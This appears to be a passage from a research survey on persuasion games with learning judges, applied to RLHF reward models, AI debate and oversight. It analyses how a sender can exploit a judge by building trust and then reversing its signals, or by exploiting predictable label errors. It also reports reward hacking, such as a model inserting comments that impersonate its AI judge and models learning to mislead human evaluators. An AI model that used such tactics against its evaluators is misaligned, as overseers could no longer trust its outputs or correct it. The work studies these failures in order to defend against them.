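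Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this cycle with small open models, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. After one round, language models that had moved far from their starting point earned negative scores from the simulated raters, even though they had been trained to score well with a reward model based on those raters' preferences. After four rounds of new data and retraining, models that had moved similarly far still earned positive scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained between the trained reward model's scores and the simulated raters' scores. Some researchers also update the judge during training. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), for example, describes a method that trains a critic together with the system it criticises.

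Theoretical work on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, has mostly studied judges who do not learn. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier work assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their own model the debaters have to learn this, but the judge still does not learn. Debate theorems of this kind assume a judge with reliable rules, while Lin and Chen's results concern one who starts out ignorant and improves.

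The same distinction matters for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe to use inside a company. Debates continue while the assistant is in use, and the developer retrains it every k steps. This retraining updates the sender, but the argument for its honesty still depends on a simulated human judge who is accurate enough from the start.

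### Feedback that contains the same mistakes

A judge who keeps learning can still learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the prosecutor calls all the guilty defendants guilty, along with a share x of all defendants who are innocent. Later, a clerk records the outcomes, but lists a fraction r of those innocent people as guilty. Among the people the prosecutor called guilty, the record then contains

0.3 + rx guilty and (1 − r)x innocent.

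The judge convicts as long as the first number is at least as large as the second, which means that

x ≤ 0.3 / (1 − 2r).

With no errors, she tolerates wrongful convictions in 30% of cases, and the prosecutor wins 60% of cases. At r = 0.2, she tolerates them in 50% of cases and he wins 80%. Once r reaches 2/7, or about 29%, he can call everyone guilty.

At r = 0.2, only half of the judge's verdicts are correct, although she would have got 70% right by ignoring the prosecutor. By her own record, she got 60% right and would have done no better by acquitting everyone, so she sees no regret. A learning rule that guarantees no regret, or even no swap regret, guarantees it only for the payoffs the judge observes.

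The calculation assumes that the clerk never lists a guilty person as innocent, that errors do not depend on the verdict, and that the judge does not know about them. If she knew r, she could correct for it. The direction of the errors also matters. If the clerk also listed a fraction r of the guilty people as innocent, the condition for conviction would become

0.3(1 − r) + rx ≥ 0.3r + (1 − r)x,

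which simplifies to x ≤ 0.3 for any r below one half. The prosecutor would be back at 60%. Errors that are equally common in both directions slow the judge's learning but do not change what she learns.

Errors are most useful to a sender who can predict them. Suppose the clerk lists 20% of innocent defendants as guilty, and the prosecutor knows which ones. Then 44 of every 100 defendants are recorded as guilty, and the prosecutor can call 44 others guilty too, for 88 convictions. Lin and Chen's theorem does apply here, with the recorded outcome as the state and a prior of 44%. It caps his payoff at 88%, but the true persuasion value is 60%.

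Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect the judge's random errors to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases that a system could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that human ratings can favour flattering answers and that even trained judges make errors in statistical reasoning. If the same false argument convinces the person who later checks the answer, the correction repeats the mistake. Running the code or measuring the outcome is safer, because the argument does not affect the result.

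Meta's data suggest that noisy labels can still be good enough for training. Nie and colleagues had three people rate each pair of responses. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen rating per pair agreed with the unanimous ratings 71.0% of the time, about as often as models trained only on unanimous ratings. But the ratings concern how engaging a response is, which can't be checked against a separate fact, so agreement among raters cannot rule out a bias they all share. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), nobody outside the developers knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems.

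Wrong verdicts also cause more mistakes when the debaters are the ones learning. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who see the judge's verdict on each debate but never the true answer. For each problem, they define d as the most mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to make if the judge follows one consistent rule. They prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised method keeps the expected number to at most 16kd. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k wrong labels cause only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

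One example shows why verdicts can be so fragile. The answer to every question is the same, either always yes or always no. Each question has four possible debates, and three of them lead the judge to the right answer. Debaters who vary their arguments can work out the answer after fewer than nine mistakes on average. But if the judge is wrong in a third of rounds whatever the debaters say, her verdicts are right only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, so they carry no information and the debaters can only guess.

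*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) includes a learning receiver in its theory but relies on perfect feedback. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and they repeat the process until a human can judge what remains. In the proof, the estimator sets its probabilities by online gradient descent, adjusting them until the prover can hardly tell them from the truth. The prover's strategy stays fixed during this learning, much like a sender's fixed scheme. The final human judgement is an oracle, meaning it is assumed to be correct.

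Their theorem leaves little room for systematic errors in that judgement. It guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of levels of smaller claims and ρ measures how strongly small errors in them affect the main claim. In their example of a claim about most studies of a drug, ρ = 4 if two-thirds of the studies support it, so the guaranteed payoff with three levels is 1/256. A wrong human judgement can be worth up to 1 to the prover, so a prover that finds one in every 256 debates could gain as much as the guaranteed payoff. The estimator could remove that reward by learning to predict the judge's errors, but its probabilities would then match the judge's verdicts instead of the truth.

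### Verdicts and scores

A judge with only two possible verdicts is safe from exploitation if she has no regret. A reward model usually gives a score, even if its training data consist of simple choices between two responses. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)),

where R_A and R_B are their scores. If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Nie and colleagues used such scores to train their chat models. They first used a method based on choosing between responses, then switched to one that uses the score of every response, which increased the number of engaged users by 1.52% in a direct comparison. Scores carry more information, but they also give the judge more than two actions.

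Suppose the courtroom judge gives each defendant a score from 0 to 1. Her loss is the squared difference between her score and the truth, which is 1 for guilty and 0 for innocent. The prosecutor's payoff is the score. A Bayesian judge's best score is her posterior probability of guilt, and these probabilities must average to the prior of 0.3, so U* = 0.3.

A judge who learns from all past cases scores each signal by the share of defendants who were guilty when she heard it. If the prosecutor is honest for the first half of the game, "guilty" earns a score of 1 and "innocent" a score of 0, and he averages 0.3. He then calls everyone guilty. After a fraction x of the second half, the score for "guilty" is

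(0.3 + 0.3x) / (0.3 + x),

which falls from 1 to about 0.46. It averages 0.61 over the second half, so he averages about 0.45 over the whole game, half as much again as U*. The judge has no regret, because the best fixed score for "guilty" would have given her the same total loss. The same plan against a judge who could only convict or acquit would have won 52.5% of cases, less than the 60% he can get with a fixed scheme.

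A prosecutor can do this without planning it. If the judge's first training data come from honest examples, he can send whichever signal currently earns the higher score. He averages 0.61 until he has faced as many cases as there were in her training data. This case is closer to how reward models work in practice, since ordinary training rewards a language model for scoring high now, not for building trust to exploit after a later update.

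The judge can prevent a lasting gain by keeping her scores calibrated, because her average score then has to be 0.3, whatever the prosecutor does.

### Old data and new data

Reward models often learn from all the preference data collected so far. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences, from online RLHF, which keeps collecting more. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online procedure that trains each new reward model on every comparison since the start. Nie and colleagues did the same at Meta. Wolf and colleagues found that using all the data worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of constant size.

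Pooling old and new data resembles the mean-based learning that makes a receiver vulnerable to a sender who reverses its signals. Wolf and colleagues' results do not show whether this is a danger in practice. Their simulated raters never changed their preferences, and no sender planned a reversal, so older data mostly made the reward model more accurate.

A neural network can also do better than simple averaging if new arguments look different from old ones. Nie and colleagues' reward model from November matched 61.9% of the ratings in one set of December data. After retraining on all the data, including the new batch, it matched 74.2%, with almost no loss on earlier batches. The model adapted without the new data having to outweigh the old. But Meta kept its rating guidelines consistent, so this didn't test what happens when the same kind of response changes from good to bad.

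Throwing away old data can be worse. Suppose the receiver in the four-action weather game retrains at fixed times on only the latest batch. The forecaster can then alternate between two kinds of batch.

1. While the receiver makes bold bets, which earn the forecaster 2 whatever the weather, the forecaster makes "low" mean a 49% chance of rain and "high" a 51% chance. After retraining, the receiver makes hedged bets.
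2. The forecaster then says "low" when the chance of rain is 80% and "high" when it is 20%, and earns 3.2 per round. After retraining, the receiver goes back to bold bets.

The forecaster averages 2.6 for as long as the game lasts, above the persuasion value of 2. The receiver averages about 3.9, less than the 5 it could get by ignoring the forecasts. A receiver who gradually discounted old days was much safer because of its intermediate responses, which retraining in batches skips. To follow this plan, the forecaster must know when the receiver retrains and on what data, and an AI system in ordinary training would not normally be rewarded for following it.

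### Arguments that never repeat

The regret bounds that treat each signal separately are useless if every argument is new. With two verdicts and 10,000 different arguments in 10,000 cases, the full-feedback bound on swap regret is about 2.4 per case, which is more than a judge could lose. To learn anything, she has to treat different arguments as similar, and her experience may not carry over to new ones. At Meta, reward models agreed with only 50–62% of the ratings in batches newer than their training data, where guessing would give 50%.

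Limiting the sender's gains is easier than judging every argument well. Lin and Chen's proof also works if one groups the rounds by the receiver's action alone. The sender therefore cannot exceed U* in the long run if approving is the right response on average across the rounds in which the judge approves, and the same holds for every other verdict.

This suggests adding a simple second stage to an AI judge. A neural network reads the argument and gives it a score. The second stage rounds the score into one of ten bands and uses a no-swap-regret rule to learn a verdict for each band from later checks. The sender then has only ten signals, however many arguments it invents. After 10,000 cases, the swap-regret bound is about 0.07 per case, which would limit the prosecutor to about 67%. After a million cases, the bound is about 0.007. Lin and Chen's theorem covers this second stage if accurate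 checks continue and the sender cannot influence the state. The theorem does not guarantee that the verdicts are useful. If the network's scores carry no information, the second stage learns to acquit everyone, whatever the score.

### When one mistake is too costly

No-regret guarantees concern averages. With two verdicts, the bound for multiplicative weights allows a total regret of about 167 wrong verdicts over 10,000 cases and about 1,665 over a million, so the average per case falls while the permitted number of mistakes grows. Penalizing wrongful approvals 100 times as heavily in the judge's payoffs does not help, because the bound grows by the same factor and still permits about as many of them.

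Mistakes may be acceptable if each one does little harm. Buhl and colleagues adopt a definition under which a setting is low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. In their example, an AI research assistant works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, which the developer resets after each run. They argue that a limited rate of errors could not cause a disaster there.

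The assistant's final research papers get a stricter check. A version of the system trained to check the paper debates it n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently passed 10% of false papers, three debates would let through 0.1%. But if the same misleading argument fooled the judge every time, three debates would still let through 10%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that a diverse jury may reduce this risk, but its members would have to make different mistakes.

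When a single decision can do irreversible harm, a judge who learns from the outcome learns too late to prevent it. A sender could be honest in 9,999 cases and deceive the judge in the one that matters, and the judge's regret would be almost zero. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument does not hold in such settings. The developer would need evidence that the system's good behavior is not just a way to avoid being retrained, and neither a good average record nor a judge with low regret can provide that.

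## Experiments with people and models that learn to read a persuader

In laboratory studies of persuasion, experimenters set the prior and the payoffs and record every signal, so they can compare people directly with a Bayesian receiver. In most of these studies, the receiver sees the signalling scheme before acting, so people do not have to work out from experience what the signals mean, although they can learn from round to round how to respond to a scheme.

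### People who can see the scheme

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) ran a version of the courtroom game with 70 participants. A computer draws a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. Before the draw, the sender chooses how often to send a "red" or "blue" message for each colour. The receiver sees these probabilities and guesses the colour of the ball. A correct guess earns the receiver $2, and a guess of red always earns the sender $2. Participants kept the same role for 25 rounds and met a new, randomly chosen partner each time.

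The prior is the same as in the drug company's problem, so the sender's best scheme is to send "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. U* is therefore two-thirds of $2, or about $1.33.

In the last ten rounds, receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the posterior was above one half and 11% of the time when it was below. A Bayesian receiver would have guessed red every time in the first case and never in the second. The wording of the message also influenced receivers, although only the probabilities should matter. When the posterior was at least one half, they guessed red 62% of the time after a "red" message and 38% of the time after a "blue" one.

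About nine in ten receivers followed a personal threshold for more than 80% of their guesses, but the thresholds varied widely. Only a quarter of receivers had a threshold within five percentage points of a Bayesian's, and others needed much more or much less evidence.

Fréchette and colleagues estimated what different schemes would earn against these receivers. The best one reveals slightly more than the standard optimal scheme, a precaution the prosecutor also takes against a judge who makes mistakes. In 35% of their choices, senders sent "blue" for about half of the blue balls, which is close to what the theory predicts. They were nearly honest in 29% of choices and sent "red" for almost every ball in 24%.

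Two other laboratory tests, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, show the risk of leaving the receiver indifferent. Fréchette and colleagues report that receivers in both tests chose the sender's preferred action only about half the time when the posterior was exactly one half. In the urn game, the standard optimal scheme would then earn the sender about $0.67, half of U*. The judge who counted past cases caused the same loss through errors in her estimates, whereas people who know that the odds are even do not reliably break ties in the sender's favour.

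Participants had more practice in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (Nguyen, 2017). Senders chose from a few schemes and got feedback about payoffs over 80 rounds. By the end, about 70% of them chose the optimal scheme. Lu (2017), who discussed the paper at a workshop, puts the share of optimal guesses by receivers above 90%. That share looks much better than the one in the urn game, but Nguyen's game was simpler and more than three times as long. Either guess is also optimal when the odds are exactly even, so receivers can't make a mistake there.

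In other sessions of the urn experiment, the sender could sometimes replace the message after seeing the ball. Receivers rightly relied more on the announced scheme when such changes were less likely. In the published version, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) describe a "commitment blindness" in some senders, who reveal too little when they are free to lie and too much when they can only hide information.

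### A liar who starts with the truth

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel had receivers judge a sender by its record, without seeing its strategy. Each game lasted 20 periods. In each period the state was 0 or 1 with equal probability, the sender reported it truthfully or falsely, and the receiver picked a number between 0 and 1. The receiver then learned the state.

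In an ordinary period, the receiver earns 100 points minus 100 times the squared distance between the chosen number and the state. Human senders earn the points the receiver loses. Period 5 counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth, and receivers don't know which kind of sender they have. In the ten standard sessions, participants played five of these games, each with a new partner.

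About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in period 5. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier averaged 292. If everyone had been fully rational, only 14% would have used this tactic, and it would have earned no more than other tactics.

By period 5, 212 of the 500 receivers had heard only true messages. Judging from the figures, the sender then lied to about 112 of them, or 53%. A receiver who knew this rate would have chosen a number about halfway between 0 and 1. On average, receivers chose a number only about 0.29 away from the message, as if the chance of a lie were 29%.

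Of these 212 receivers, 57% trusted the sender at least as much in period 5 as before, and 24% became more careful. Over the first five periods, the first group averaged 615 points and the second 695. Always choosing 0.5 would have guaranteed 675 points, so the first group did worse on average than if they had ignored the sender. Low regret over a long game would not have helped them much, because more than half of the points at stake in those five periods depended on one decision.

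In this tactic, as in the forecaster's reversal of "low" and "high", the sender builds trust and then abuses it. The forecaster profits for thousands of rounds because the receiver is slow to react to the change, whereas receivers in the experiment reacted at once. After a first lie, they moved on average 0.475 away from the message, which is close to ignoring it. After four truths and one lie, a receiver who only counted truths and lies would have put the chance of another lie at 20%.

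People had good reason to stop relying on the old record so quickly. The instructions told them that the computer never lied and that human senders lied about half the time, so a single lie identified the sender as human. Without these instructions, they might have taken longer. Telling receivers what the senders earned made little difference in the first two games, but some receivers learned to use this information in later games.

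### Advertisers and low regret

A few dozen rounds are too few to tell whether someone's regret goes to zero. Advertisers on a search engine make the same kind of decision far more often. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015), which Braverman and colleagues cite as evidence of no-regret learning, studies one week of bidding on Bing by nine advertiser accounts in the same industry. All nine changed their bids frequently, sometimes several times an hour, so software probably set most of the bids.

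Calculating regret requires knowing what a click is worth to the advertiser, which only the advertiser knows. So for each advertisement, Nekipelov and colleagues chose the click value that made the bidding look best, then calculated how far the advertiser's payoff fell short of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

For almost 30% of the advertisements, the shortfall was practically zero or negative. For the rest, it was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%, so the average over all advertisements was about 14%. Nekipelov and colleagues think that many of these advertisers were still learning, and in a market where new campaigns start every day, some may never finish. The data therefore support the no-regret assumption for some of the bidding but don't settle whether it holds for most of it. They also come from an auction, where nobody sends the bidder signals.

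### Models trained against a fixed judge

Language models can play many more rounds than people, and researchers can check their answers automatically. Most experiments train the sender and keep the judge fixed. The main danger in these experiments is reward hacking, in which the sender earns reward from the judge's errors without doing the task better.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that models trained on an imperfect reward to answer questions and write programs learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded models only for correct answers and working programs, correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators said they were unsure.

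A persuader may find it harder to mislead a judge when an opponent argues the other side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. As the models got better at winning, their debates became more useful for finding the right answer, by a small but statistically significant amount. A single model arguing for an assigned answer helped the judge less, partly because the judge never learned how strong the case for the other answer was.

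Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked a judge through whole training runs at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge instead of people. The sender was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solving competition-style mathematics problems. The receiver was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The sender's reward was the share of votes that judged its answer correct. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, and never updated the judge.

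With no opponent, the sender's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. It learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and earned the share of the votes that the solver lost. The same model played both roles and learned from both. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. This helps developers who have no correct answers to check solutions against and so cannot tell when to stop training.

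The judge did not learn in this experiment, but it was helped by a critic that did. Each time the solver found a new way to mislead the judge, the critic could earn more reward by exposing it. In preliminary tests with critics that did not learn, debate did no better than training without an opponent.

A learning critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting it to 150 words, which also kept it from fully explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations. Allowing the solver to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

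They also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved slowly when trained to convince the judge of the truth. Unlike a fixed judge, a judge that learned from checked cases could have discovered that this critic was reliable.

Other debate experiments have had less success. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the task. The model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of its easier problems, and the researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The DeepMind model still had much to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions.

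Two further studies show that the outcome also depends on the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong judge, which both scored answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. A panel of reference models provided the true score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on a language model's judgements with training on an exact score. The scores in the table are not comparable between studies.

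| Study | Fixed judge | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Smaller model, no critic | Peaked at 72.6%, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues | Smaller model, with a learning critic | Peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it |
| Kenton and colleagues | Exact answer checker | Peaked at 77.3% |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time | Peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps |
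| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Agreed with the panel 92% of the time | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Language model | Rose from 0.731 to 0.865 in 150 steps |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Exact score | Rose from 0.731 to 0.871 in 150 steps |

A more accurate judge delays the decline, though even the strong judge in the rubric study gave credit for some answers that the panel rejected. In the last study, the language-model judge did almost as well as the exact score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* explains that a model exploits a judge's errors only if the judge overrates something the model can learn to do. The training was also short, so a decline might have come later.

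By the end of that run, the judge gave the model's training answers full marks. But the model had also improved at the task, whereas the prosecutor cannot change how many defendants are guilty.

### Judges that change during training

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a verifier could check, and repeatedly retrained the verifier. They found a tension between solving problems correctly and writing solutions that are easy to check. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a small model trained only to be correct solved 57.0% of the test problems, while one trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' solved 22.3%.

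The 2026 paper avoids the loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the faithful translator, rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. A "sneaky" translator tries to write convincing proofs of wrong answers. Accuracy with this method was 56.9%. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool. This is expected of a receiver that learns, although the comparison covers only two rounds.

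*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model while the language model is training. It combines rules, which are precise but inflexible, with a reward model that compares each response with a reference answer. The method performed better than either kind of reward alone, and the updates reduced the reward hacking that often occurs with a fixed reward model.

Wolf and colleagues' simulation of repeated RLHF comes closest to directly comparing a fixed judge with an updated one. Updating clearly helped, but later reward models usually had more data as well as newer data. One variant separates these effects by training a new reward model each round, from the same starting point, on only the latest batch of preferences. This reward model had no more data than the first, yet language models that moved far from their own starting point still earned positive scores from the simulated raters. New examples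 of the sender's behaviour therefore helped even without a larger dataset.

The language model did not always recover when the reward model was updated. In most of the runs, the language model was reset to its original state before each round. When it continued from its latest version instead, it exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average score from the simulated raters never rose above zero in the third or fourth. In the theory, a sender can switch to any scheme at once, but a language model that has spent thousands of training steps learning to exploit a reward model may be unable to change so easily when the reward model improves.

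Kenton and colleagues expect debate to work better than updating the reward model as AI systems become more capable, because the critic improves along with the model it criticises. Their experiments did not include an updated judge, so the prediction remains untested. Updating the reward model required new ratings in every round for Wolf and colleagues and requires reference answers in *Cooper*, but the DeepMind critic learned only from the fixed judge's votes.

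A judge can also learn from a persuader's arguments before it has to judge them. In *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), a judge reads a debate about a video and then decides whether the video is a scam. A judge trained only on arguments from another source might be unprepared for the ones its own debater makes. The method therefore splits the training videos into two halves and trains a debater on each. Each debater then produces debates about the half it wasn't trained on, and the judge learns from these, so it never trains on debates about videos the debater has already studied. The judge also sees some videos without any debate.

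### Language models as both players

In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models play persuasion games in which the receiver could also make demands. They tested five models on problems with known solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave answers close enough to the theory to continue.

In the main game, the sender gets (1 + 2x)/3 and the receiver gets (1 − 2x)/3, where x is between 0 and 1/2. These are the payoffs when a third of all candidates are good and the sender recommends every good candidate and a fraction x of the bad ones. If the sender is honest (x = 0), each side gets 1/3. Under the standard optimal scheme (x = 1/2), the sender gets 2/3 and the receiver gets 0.

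When the sender always made the proposals, o3 reached agreements that gave the sender 0.66 on average, almost the whole persuasion value. When the two sides took turns proposing, the side whose proposal succeeded got 0.49 on average. The standard deviation was 0.17, about what would result if half of the 12 runs ended in equal shares and half gave everything to the proposer. Lin and colleagues conclude that a sender's advantage comes partly from being able to propose first and partly from its information.

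The receiver in this experiment knew the whole game from the start, and the prompts told both sides to be rational and self-interested. The two sides usually agreed on the first or second proposal. The results therefore show how well the models could reason about a persuasion problem, but not how they would learn from experience.

### Swap regret and reversals

None of these studies measures swap regret, and none looks for a sender that reverses its signals to exploit a slow learner. Nekipelov and colleagues measure ordinary regret, and the liars in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment abuse trust once, without relying on the receiver to react slowly.

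Kenton and colleagues' method could be extended to measure swap regret. They score the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from the numbers of right and wrong approvals and rejections. With two verdicts, these four counts are also enough to calculate swap regret over a whole run. If a correct verdict earns the judge 1 and a wrong one 0, she has swap regret only if most of her approvals or most of her rejections are wrong.

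By that measure, a judge can be useless for training and still have no regret. At the peak without a critic, about 73% of the solver's answers were correct. A judge who approved all of them would have had zero correlation with the truth but no swap regret, because rejecting them all would have been worse. The solver's persuasion value would have been 1, since the judge would approve everything even without reading the solutions. If a wrong approval instead lowered the judge's payoff by three times as much as a right one raised it, and rejections left it unchanged, approving everything would give her swap regret of about 0.1 per answer. Whether regret reveals the problem therefore depends on how the judge's payoffs reflect the harm from wrong approvals.

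To test for the reversal strategy, researchers would have to reward the sender for its total payoff over many updates of the judge. Kenton et al. and Wolf et al. rewarded each response only according to the judge's current opinion. The game would also need to be long, because the forecaster gained much less per round over 10,000 rounds than over a million. The longest of the laboratory experiments with people lasted 80 rounds.
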